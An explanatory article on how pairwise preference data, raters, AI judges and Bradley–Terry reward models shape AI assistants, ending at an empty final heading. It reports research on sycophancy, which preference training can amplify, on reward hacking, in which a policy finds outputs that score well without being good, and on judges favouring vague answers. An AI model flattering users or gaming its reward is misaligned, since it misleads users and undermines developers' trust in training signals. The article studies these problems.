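# How pairwise preference data trains reward models and AI assistants, and why it favours broadly agreeable answers

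## What preference comparisons are for, and three senses of an agreeable answer

Preference training is one stage in turning a language model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. A person or a second language model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and adjust the model so that responses like the preferred ones become more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because one model is trained on many people's choices, the training also determines how the assistant handles questions on which tastes differ, mostly without anyone deciding how it should.

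### From base model to assistant

An assistant starts out as a base model. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and prediction is all that a base model does. Given a question, it often carries on with the text instead of answering. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, uses the capital of Italy as its example: a base model may follow that question with more quiz questions, because that is how quizzes usually run. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, show OpenAI's GPT-3 doing much the same. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story requests. Asked what a list in some computer code was for, it produced four multiple-choice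 options. (They picked the prompts to make the point, though not the outputs.)

Supervised fine-tuning deals with most of this. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, with demonstrations from hired contractors. Recent datasets can be far larger. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, used about nine million examples, some of which came from other language models. After this stage, the model answers questions. Preference training then makes some of its possible answers more likely than others.

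Post-training is everything done to a model after pretraining, and it takes comparatively little computing and time. The reinforcement learning for Ouyang and colleagues' largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model, built with all data and code in the open, that took about 47 days to pretrain and about nine to post-train. Post-training's effect on users is disproportionately large. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

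### One prompt and two poems

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, the machine-learning researcher Lambert describes asking two commercial models in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy couplets about a fish who finds new joys every day in a small round bowl. The other wrote a poem that rhymes more loosely and draws on the fish's three-second memory. Most people who read both poems could pick one, though no program can determine which is better.

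Suppose a rater, the person who picks between the responses, chooses the tidy couplets. The prompt, the two poems and the label together make up a preference pair, with one chosen response and one rejected. "Chosen" means only that a response beat the alternative shown, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, so both poems could be bad.

The model being trained is called the policy, and it can be thought of as a probability distribution over responses. Suppose it answers the goldfish request with tidy couplets 60 times in 100 and with something looser the other 40 times. Preference training shifts these odds, perhaps to 80 and 20, rather than storing the winning poem for reuse. Because the same parameters produce every response, training also shifts the odds on other prompts.

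Raters can't sit beside the policy and judge every poem it tries. So developers usually fit a reward model to the preference pairs: a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, higher for the kind of response that raters chose. If the couplets get 1.3 and the looser poem 0.4, the reward gap is 0.9. Only the gap means anything, since adding ten to both numbers would leave every predicted choice as it was. Lambert lists what that one number has to stand for: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's own culture and the interface the rater used. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.)

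Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from just before preference training, called the reference model. The usual set-up penalises the policy for moving away from it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons for this penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It keeps the policy's outputs near the ones on which the reward model learned its scores, and it discourages the policy from producing only one kind of output. So in 2020 developers already expected optimisation to reduce variety if nothing restrained it.

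### Where the method came from

The statistical method behind preference comparisons dates from the late 1920s, when the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out how to turn wins and losses into ratings for chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his own interest to taste tests, where no measuring instrument exists and tasters tire quickly. In one of the 1952 examples, two judges compare roast pork from hogs fed different diets. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to large neural networks. People compared clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each a second or two long, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons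 collected in under an hour. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, in 2022, about 40 contractors ranked responses to many kinds of instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents the InstructGPT sequence of fine-tuning, reward model and policy optimisation as the standard pipeline, with the warning that companies rarely run it only once.

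### Why comparisons, and not model answers or scores

People can recognise things they can't produce. This is one reason to have them compare answers, even though writing good answers for the model to copy seems simpler. For example, anyone can say which of two attempts by a simulated one-legged robot looks more like a backflip, even though nobody can demonstrate one with that robot's body. Lambert makes the same argument about text, saying that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing the good one, for both human raters and AI judges.

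Imitation also has flaws as a training method. Stiennon and colleagues noted that the usual training objective doesn't separate serious errors from minor ones, such as inventing a fact from picking the wrong synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration, including the poor ones. In their tests, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated such summaries, the figure was 43%. So training on comparisons can make a model better than the people whose writing it started from. However, part of the advantage came from length. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, and for the 6.7-billion-parameter models length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation. Training on comparisons rewards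 whatever raters respond to, which won't always be what the developers intended.

Christiano and colleagues used comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, even though a score from one to ten would seem to hold more information. They also tested both methods without people, using a computer to supply either the true score of each clip or the true winner of each pair. On the simulated robots, learning from winners worked much better, probably because the scores varied so widely in scale. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better. The case for comparisons is therefore good but doesn't hold for every task. Part of it also depends on how hard people find scoring, which the computer test didn't measure.

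Pairwise labels don't record how strongly a rater prefers an answer, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists as the known drawback of this kind of data. A rater who barely prefers the couplets and a rater who loves them give the same label. If six people slightly prefer one goldfish poem and four strongly prefer the other, the first poem wins. This hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters a lot for distinctive answers that some users value highly and others don't want at all, because strong liking from a few people is the main thing in their favour.

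### Beside rewards that a program can check

Developers no longer rely on comparisons alone. For some tasks, a program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its unit tests, which are small programs that try the code out. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that it is used mostly in mathematics and coding, and describes a newer method, rubrics, for open-ended tasks. A rubric breaks quality down into explicit criteria. A language model judges a response on each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward. These methods can overlap with preference comparisons. Lambert describes preference pairs that need no rater, in which a correct solution is the chosen response and an incorrect one is the rejected response.

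Recipes differ on where the comparisons go. Ettinger and colleagues put them in the middle, after supervised fine-tuning and before the verifiable rewards. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last of eight stages, for open-ended quality that no hard check can reach. Their reason was reward hacking, in which a policy finds outputs that score well without being good. A judge of open-ended quality is the easiest reward to fool, so they gave the policy the least time to work on it. (They call the stage RLHF although the recipe involved no new human annotation.)

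That last stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with a rival's, from 83.1% to 89.1% on its main set of hard prompts. The win rate on creative writing rose much more, from 38.6% to 53.0%, which is plausible because creative writing has no answer key. But a win rate is a tally of preferences, so the gain shows that the responses became more preferred, which is what the stage trained for. It doesn't show whether the stories became more alike. Creative writing was still the only benchmark on which the finished model trailed the official release built on the same base model, at 53.0% against 60.3%.

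If a recipe like this is typical, comparisons now mostly influence advice, tone, explanation and fiction. Those are also the areas where people complain that assistants are too agreeable.

### Three senses of "agreeable"

The complaint can mean at least three things, and discussions of preference training often run them together.

An answer is broadly acceptable to a population of users when few of them reject it, whether or not it is anyone's first choice. The 1952 pork tasting is a small example. Two judges made 15 comparisons each. Judge 1 gave the three diets 1, 7 and 7 wins, and Judge 2 gave them 7, 5 and 3, for totals of 8, 12 and 10. Judge 2's clear favourite finished last, and the diet that did reasonably well with both judges won. Thirty comparisons are too few to support conclusions about pork, but Bradley used them to show how pooled data can hide disagreement between judges. Raters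 of AI responses commonly disagree too. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the researchers concede that the average rater's preference may be the wrong target when raters disagree.

An answer can also be conventional in what it recommends or how it is worded. This depends on how much the text resembles other text, not on whether anyone likes it. Lambert's two goldfish poems, from the competing companies Anthropic and OpenAI, give an idea of conventional wording. Both are titled "The Optimistic Goldfish", and both describe the fish as "bright and bold". The title more or less repeats the request, and one pair of poems can't show whether preference training, pretraining or chance produced the shared phrase.

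An answer can also agree with the person asking. This is usually called sycophancy, which Lambert defines as over-agreeing with the user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, even at the expense of truth. Preference training can make it worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 more than doubled at the DPO stage.

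One prompt can show how conventional, broadly acceptable and distinctive answers differ. Suppose thousands of people ask an assistant whether they should leave their job to write a novel. The conventional answer is to follow your passion but build up some savings first. That advice is familiar, and a fair number of the people asking would find it useless. Another answer might suggest taking two weeks of leave, writing every morning, and seeing on the last day whether a third week sounds appealing. Hardly anyone would object to that, so it is broadly acceptable, though not conventional. A distinctive answer might be that nobody finishes a first novel in the evenings and the user should resign on Monday. A few people would remember that answer for years, but most would not want it.

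An assistant could send any one of those answers to every user. But if one user adds that she has already decided to resign, and another that he thinks resigning would be reckless, a sycophantic assistant praises her courage and his prudence, giving them opposite advice.

This matters for measuring the problem. If a researcher samples a hundred responses to a question that omits the user's opinion, conventional answers will show up as low output diversity, meaning that the responses differ little from one another. Sycophancy shows up only when the prompts include users' opinions, and it then makes the responses more varied. An assistant could therefore score better on diversity while becoming more sycophantic.

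A single response can be agreeable in more than one sense. Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The reply offered several theories of how a sock might help, noted that no hard evidence supports them, and left the matter to each individual. It goes along with the user's premise and hedges so widely that there is little left to disagree with. The researchers suspected that the model accepted the premise because few of its training prompts contained false ones. They had also told their raters to reward epistemic humility, which may have taught the reward model to favour hedging.

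## Collecting the comparisons from raters and AI judges

Before training starts, developers choose the prompts, the models that answer them, the instructions for raters and the rule for settling disagreements. Most companies keep these choices private. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it, and the largest recent human datasets belong to NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these datasets in enough detail to follow the process from the first prompt to the last filter. The dataset contains 40,476 preference pairs, and more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on it.

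### Prompts and candidate responses

Wang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat-1M and ShareGPT, two public collections of real conversations with chatbots, and sampled them to cover a range of topics, difficulty levels and languages. Logged prompts resemble what users ask, but raters had instructions to skip several kinds, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice. A reward model trained on these pairs therefore has to extrapolate when it scores answers to questions such as which debt to pay off first.

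The next step is to sample candidate responses, either from the model in training or from other models. Lambert reports a common assumption that they should come from the current model or a close relative, because each model family has its own patterns, which the reward model has to score accurately. He adds that the need for this isn't well documented. Song (2026) writes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that stronger outside models supply good responses, but the model in training then learns from text it would rarely write itself. Its own responses avoid that mismatch, but they take more computing to generate and some will be poor. Wang and colleagues used 17 models and paired responses from two different models for each prompt.

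Using many models doesn't guarantee varied answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the models almost never write the religious reply, no rater can choose it, and the dataset won't show that anyone wanted it.

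To see how often this happens, they surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and put the same everyday prompts to 21 leading models. They sorted the responses on two scales used to compare countries' values. One runs from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to self-expression. In every country, people chose responses from all four combinations. The models' English responses were almost all secular and self-expressive, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. Ordinary samples of four candidate responses included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time.

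Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, didn't reliably help. Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single reply raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. So the models could write the missing answers but mostly didn't. Because they were finished assistants, earlier preference training may have caused some of their narrowness, and training on new pairs sampled from them would pass it on.

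A model's other habits can enter the data in the same way. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found that when a model's better answers also tend to be biased, RLHF can amplify the bias along with the quality, because a label records which response won but not why.

### Instructions, raters and scales

Raters need to know what "better" means, so the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines rank the criteria. Overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness, then clarity, with length and complexity of language used only as tie-breakers. This ranking works well for factual questions. In one example from the guidelines, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. Raters should prefer a response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong over one that names England but gets the date and city right.

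It works less well for questions of taste. The same ranking applies to every rater and nearly every prompt, and raters can credit surprise or a strong voice only as part of "helpfulness". Under the guidelines, raters should also generally prefer the response that addresses the uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. Like the instruction to InstructGPT's raters to reward epistemic humility, this rule can favour hedging, even when a rater would personally prefer a bolder answer such as "resign on Monday".

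But vague instructions would also cause problems, because raters may interpret them differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Their labels would then conflict even if their tastes were identical. Instructions do seem to influence what raters attend to, or at least what they write down. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series, NVIDIA told raters to judge substance. Only 5.9% of their written reasons mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned factors related to sycophancy, though raters can respond to style without mentioning it.

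The person who wrote the prompt can also rate the responses. They know what they wanted, and in a live conversation someone has to pick a reply before the next turn can begin. But they may hold an opinion that a response can flatter. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether someone else should do the rating, to avoid sycophancy. An independent rater has less reason to favour a flattering response but has to guess what the prompt writer wanted. A rater who has to guess will probably pick the safer answer, although none of these studies tests that.

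Developers also decide how many people rate each pair. With a fixed budget, one rater per pair covers the most prompts, while several show whether people agree. Human preference data is expensive, and Lambert's example of a small contract comes to about $500,000. Wang and colleagues paid for three to five raters per pair.

Raters also use a scale to record how strongly they prefer one response. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and scales with an even number of points that force a choice. Wang and colleagues used six points, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero for a tie. Raters could reject both responses as invalid, but under the guidelines, if they thought the two were equal, they had to lean slightly towards the shorter one. They also had to use "slightly better" when the difference was minor or a matter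 of personal preference, so even a strong personal preference counted as slight. Developers often reduce the grades to a winner and a loser before they train the reward model.

### Five raters and one winner

Suppose five raters compare the two goldfish poems. Three find the tidy couplets slightly better and give −1. The other two find the looser poem much better and give 3.

The couplets win a majority vote, three to two. The average of all five labels is (−1 − 1 − 1 + 3 + 3) / 5 = 0.6, which rounds to 1, meaning the looser poem is slightly better. HelpSteer3-Preference keeps only the three labels that agree most, here the three −1s, so the couplets win and both dissenting labels are dropped. When the result is reduced to a winner and a loser, the training data list the couplets as chosen and the looser poem as rejected, as they would if all five raters had strongly preferred the couplets.

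Majority voting is statistically well justified when one response really is better. If each rater independently picks the better response 70% of the time, a majority of five raters will pick it about 84% of the time. This calculation assumes that raters in the minority made a mistake, but when the responses are poems, those raters may just have different tastes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined how often this happens in two datasets that had several labels per pair. Raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs in one, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. They then read samples of the disputed pairs to find out why. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the responses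 in only 14% and 24%. One disputed prompt asked for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and it's hard to see what a correct label would be. Taking the majority label is nonetheless standard practice, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues note. (A reward model that learns from such labels tends to score disputed pairs about as decisively as agreed ones.)

Many developers also filter the comparisons they collect. Wang and colleagues drop a pair if the three labels they keep still differ by more than two points, because they take this to mean that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something. They average and round the remaining labels, and they leave pairs that round to zero out of reward-model training. Together, these rules ensure that the three labels for every pair used in training favour the same response. The scale has no zero, so labels on opposite sides can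 only be within two points of each other if they are −1 and 1. Any mix of three such labels averages to a third of a point either way, which rounds to zero.

This filtering affects how to read published agreement figures. The usual measure is weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 after filtering, which they credit to the filtering, careful recruitment and quality control. Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept all the labels and found 0.39 for HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for MultiPref. The 0.89 figure covers only labels already selected for agreement, but the datasets differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of filtering.

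Filtering out disagreement is partly justified, since some of it comes from people misreading the task. *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges that some also comes from real differences in taste, and presents its two-point cut-off as a compromise. Dropping a distinctive answer's pair is probably better for that answer than recording it as the loser, but the reward model then has no direct evidence about it and must generalise from pairs on which raters agreed. NVIDIA also removed labels from HelpSteer2 raters who consistently disagreed with others, a rule that can exclude careful raters with unusual taste as well as careless ones.

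### Whether a rater would give the same answer twice

Asking the same person to rate the same response again is a better way to distinguish carelessness from personal taste. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. One rater saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" answered with a friendly greeting, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

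The researchers classified 44 repeats in which a rater's scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers people give without having an opinion. Another 14 looked like opinions formed on the spot, as when a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model. Estimates of how common such reversals are vary, from about 20% of near-duplicate exchanges in the main count to about 55% in a robustness check on a much larger set of matches.

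Ghafouri and colleagues' main figure comes from another dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They report that leaving out the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The detailed results are harder to interpret, because restricting the panel to either half of the raters changes verdicts. In simulated panels of five, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did.

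"Consistent" is also used unusually here, to mean that a rater's scores varied little within a theme such as self-harm, compared with that rater's usual spread. Someone who thinks that some self-harm prompts are dangerous and others harmless could count as inconsistent just for scoring them differently. The more consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so filtering this way would make the labels stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would produce a better reward model.

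These scores were for single items, and the researchers accept that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes easier, especially when one is clearly better. Their evidence is therefore most worrying for close calls and questions of value. A three-to-two split in those cases may reflect a real difference in taste, or two people who would have answered differently at another time, and one round of labels isn't enough to tell which.

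### AI judges

Many developers have a language model compare the responses instead, largely because it is cheaper. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used GPT-4o to score responses to 271,000 prompts. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost at about $10,000, or roughly four cents a prompt.

An AI judge works from a judge prompt, which contains the user's request, the responses and the criteria. Wang and colleagues published one they wrote for a judge model they had trained. It lists factors such as correctness, clarity, relevance and creativity, and the model must analyse the responses step by step, score each out of five and then rank them on a six-point scale. Even if both responses get the same score, the model must "differentiate them strictly", so two equally good poems will still produce a winner.

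The criteria can also be written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model critiqued and revised responses using such principles, and the process generated preference labels. Written principles let outsiders see what the judge is supposed to reward. But a developer still has to choose them, and a single judge then applies one interpretation of them to every pair. A group of human raters might instead split three to two, and someone could notice the disagreement.

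Song lists three known biases of AI judges, which tend to favour the response that comes first, the longer response, and responses from their own model family. Developers can deal with the first bias by asking the judge twice and swapping the order of the responses. Suppose a judge picks the couplets 70% of the time when they come first and 50% when they come second. The average, 60%, is the judge's preference with the effect of position removed. If the judge gives only one verdict per order and picks the first response both times, the developer can record a tie or discard the pair.

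Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct for bias related to length or model family, because these stay the same in either position. To address these biases, Song describes adjusting scores for length and using a judge from a different family. People seem less prone to position bias, at least in HelpSteer3-Preference, where the average label was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

How well AI judges agree with people depends on the question. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a GPT-4o judge which of two responses better fitted a named value, such as secularism, it matched their own labels 80 to 91% of the time. Overall quality is harder to judge. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the rank correlation between a GPT-4o judge's scores and human scores was about 0.43 across all responses, and about 0.28 on those that people disagreed about most. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because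 a judge has less of a common opinion to match when people's scores conflict. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently name a winner even when people are split, so their labels don't show that people disagreed about the pair.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a test of AI judges and reward models on pairs of answers that differed in a single feature, such as vagueness, jargon or excessive agreement with the user. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, and in more than half of those about vagueness or jargon. The researchers built the pairs to expose biases, so the judges and reward models should disagree with people less often on ordinary pairs. Even so, a judge that favours vague answers more than people do will push an assistant towards answers that are hard to object to.

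### Pairs without a judge

Developers can also build preference pairs without judging the responses. Geng and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each of the Tülu 3 prompts, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen without comparing the two. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3's average over 11 benchmarks, although neither small model was stronger than the model being trained. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) similarly reports that, for reasoning, pairs favouring a 7-billion-parameter model over a 3-billion-parameter one helped about as much as pairs from a far stronger model whose answers a program had checked.

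One of Geng and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests why this works. They started with a model that used about six bold section headings per response and trained it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two. Imitating the three-heading responses had reduced the number to about four, but training on the pairs raised it to 81, with nearly every word a new heading. The model had learned from the pairs to use more headings, and it used far more than either example contained.

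That is useful when the larger model in each pair reasons better. But it may also be more polished or more accommodating, and the policy can learn those differences too. If the smaller model writes the more original poem, the poem is still labelled rejected, because the label depends only on which model wrote it. Mixing generators seems to improve quality, at least. In one comparison in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), the average benchmark gain was 0.55% with a single pair of models and 1.45% with many pairs.

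Current recipes combine the methods. For the DPO stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added pairs labelled by a GPT judge and multi-turn conversations to these judge-free pairs, and took steps to stop the data from favouring long responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the data for the 7-billion-parameter model contained 125,000 judge-free pairs, 125,000 judged pairs and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. It also reports that training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the judge-free pairs alone.

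## Fitting a reward model to the comparisons

Once raters or AI judges have labelled the pairs, developers fit a reward model that can score unlabelled responses. Most assume that scores relate to choices as the Bradley–Terry model describes. This works well when raters mostly want the same thing. When they don't, the rewards reflect how many people chose a response but give little indication of how much they wanted it.

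### From choices to rewards

Bradley and Terry gave every item a positive strength. If the tidy goldfish couplets have strength p₁ and the looser poem has strength p₂, a rater picks the couplets with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Neural networks output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, replaces each strength with exp(r), where r is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁) then gives

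P(couplets chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The two poems had rewards of 1.3 and 0.4, and their gap of 0.9 gives a 71% chance that a rater picks the couplets, while a gap of zero would give a 50% chance.

Because the formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and raters always compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt wouldn't change any predicted choice. A poem with a reward of 3 therefore isn't necessarily better than a tax answer with a reward of 1.

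The size of the gap between two rewards is meaningful only because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the amount of noise, or randomness, in people's choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each response can have its own noise level, doubling every reward and every noise level leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

### The loss and one update

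Training searches for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise. For one pair with reward gap Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected), it is

loss = −log σ(Δ)

Its derivative with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(Δ)). By the chain rule, the gradient for the network's parameters θ is

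∇loss = −(1 − σ(Δ)) × (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected))

A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The weight, 1 − σ(Δ), is the model's predicted probability that the rater would prefer the rejected response, so pairs the model gets badly wrong have the most influence.

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.0 and the rejected one 1.5. The gap is −0.5, so the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.378. The loss is −ln(0.378) = 0.97, and the weight is 0.62. If training could move the two scores directly, a step size of 0.1 would raise the chosen score to 1.062 and lower the rejected score to 1.438. The probability of the rater's choice would rise to 0.407. Further steps would raise the chosen response's score above the other's, and the updates would shrink as the gap grew. At a gap of 3, the weight is 0.05.

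The step changes the network's parameters, which also affect the scores of other responses. If the couplets won, other tidy rhymes will probably score a little higher too. This lets a reward model score poems that no rater has read, and it can also lead the model to score tidy rhymes higher in general.

### What a reward model looks like

A reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal state at the last token of the response into one number. Lambert implements the model in about a dozen lines of code and the loss in three. He notes that developers usually make only one pass through the data, because more passes lead to overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues also had to limit overfitting with InstructGPT, whose raters ranked several responses at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt in the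 same training batch and averaged their losses.

One alternative is an outcome reward model, which estimates at every token whether the answer will be correct. Another is a process reward model, which grades each step of the reasoning. Both need labels for correctness, so they suit mathematics better than poetry. A generative reward model writes out a judgment before giving a score or a winner, as AI judges do. According to Lambert, generative reward models tend to do worse than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks, but developers use them widely. Other designs predict a range of rewards for each response, usually as an average and a variance.

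### What the reward gap records

Suppose a fraction p of raters prefers response A to response B, and all their labels go into training. The average loss for the pair is −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ)), and its slope is σ(Δ) − p. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which is where the predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose A. The best gap is therefore

Δ = ln(p / (1 − p))

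If 95% of raters mildly prefer A, the fitted gap is ln(19) = 2.94. If 60% strongly prefer A, the gap is ln(1.5) = 0.41. The first gap is about seven times as large, even though the preference is weaker, because the calculation uses only the share of raters who prefer A.

The Bradley–Terry model provides a reasonable basis for treating agreement as a sign of strength. Fang and colleagues explain that the model is equivalent to assuming that each response has one underlying value, that random noise is added to this value at every judgment, and that the rater picks whichever response comes out higher. The noise rarely reverses a large difference in value but often reverses a small one, so under this assumption more agreement means a bigger difference. But like the case for majority voting, this treats the 40% in the minority as mistaken rather than as having different tastes.

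Some evidence suggests the assumption is reasonable for one person at a time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

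The link looks weaker between people. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong judgments from some HelpSteer3 raters predicted that another rater would agree. Agreement was only 3.65 percentage points higher for strong judgments than for weak ones. The difference had little room to be larger, because agreement was already 100% for all but the weakest judgments, probably as a result of the dataset's filtering.

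Developers can make the loss account for how strongly raters preferred a response. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the reward gap, which was larger when the preference was stronger, so a strongly preferred response needed a bigger lead to reach the same loss. In the goldfish example, three raters found the couplets slightly better and two found the looser poem much better. Without margins, the couplets lead by 0.41. With a margin of 0 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", and all five labels kept in the data, the best fit puts the looser poem ahead by 0.48.

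That result depends on the margins, which are the developer's guess at how much more "much better" means than "slightly better". Two raters may also use these labels differently. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

An even split is harder still to interpret. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one round of anonymous forced choices can't show what caused the split. The raters might be answering at random, half might firmly prefer one response and half the other, or everyone might have called it a tie if the form had allowed one. All three produce the same labels and the same fitted gap of zero, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help.

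Asking the same raters again does help separate lasting disagreement from inconsistency. In a 60–40 split, two different raters disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If individual raters contradict their own earlier answers just as often, none of the split is lasting disagreement, and if they never do, all of it is. Letting raters abstain or declare a tie then shows how much of the inconsistency was indifference. The proof assumes that people answer afresh the second time, which may not be true if they remember the question. Repeat labelling is also expensive. Saravanan and colleagues' main simulation used 512 single labels per question, plus up to 64 repeats, while NVIDIA paid for three to five raters per pair.

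### Unanimous pairs

When everyone agrees, ln(p / (1 − p)) has no finite value, because it grows without limit as p approaches 1. Widening the gap between the scores always lowers the loss, from 0.049 at a gap of 3 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, but the loss never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, though more and more slowly.

This also affects many pairs on which raters disagreed. When a developer replaces five labels with the majority winner, a three-to-two split contributes the same loss as a unanimous vote, and the reward gap that minimises the loss for the split pair rises from 0.41 to infinity.

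In practice, several things keep the gaps finite. Stopping after one pass through the data ends training while the gaps are still growing. The network also can't adjust each pair separately, so similar pairs with opposite winners limit each other's gaps. Developers can also add an explicit penalty on large gaps. With a penalty of 0.025 × Δ², for example, the best gap for a unanimous pair is about 2.1. The final gap therefore depends on the penalty and the length of training as well as on the raters.

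When reward gaps are extreme, one kind of answer can also win most comparisons but have a lower average reward than the alternatives. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves this for answers that agree with the user. For example, if 95% of agreeing answers have a reward of 3, the other 5% have a reward of −100, and all non-agreeing answers have a reward of 0, a randomly chosen agreeing answer beats a non-agreeing one about 90% of the time. But the average reward for agreeing answers is −2.15, because the Bradley–Terry model represents near-certain losses with enormous gaps, and the few very bad answers pull the average down.

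### Disputed pairs in practice

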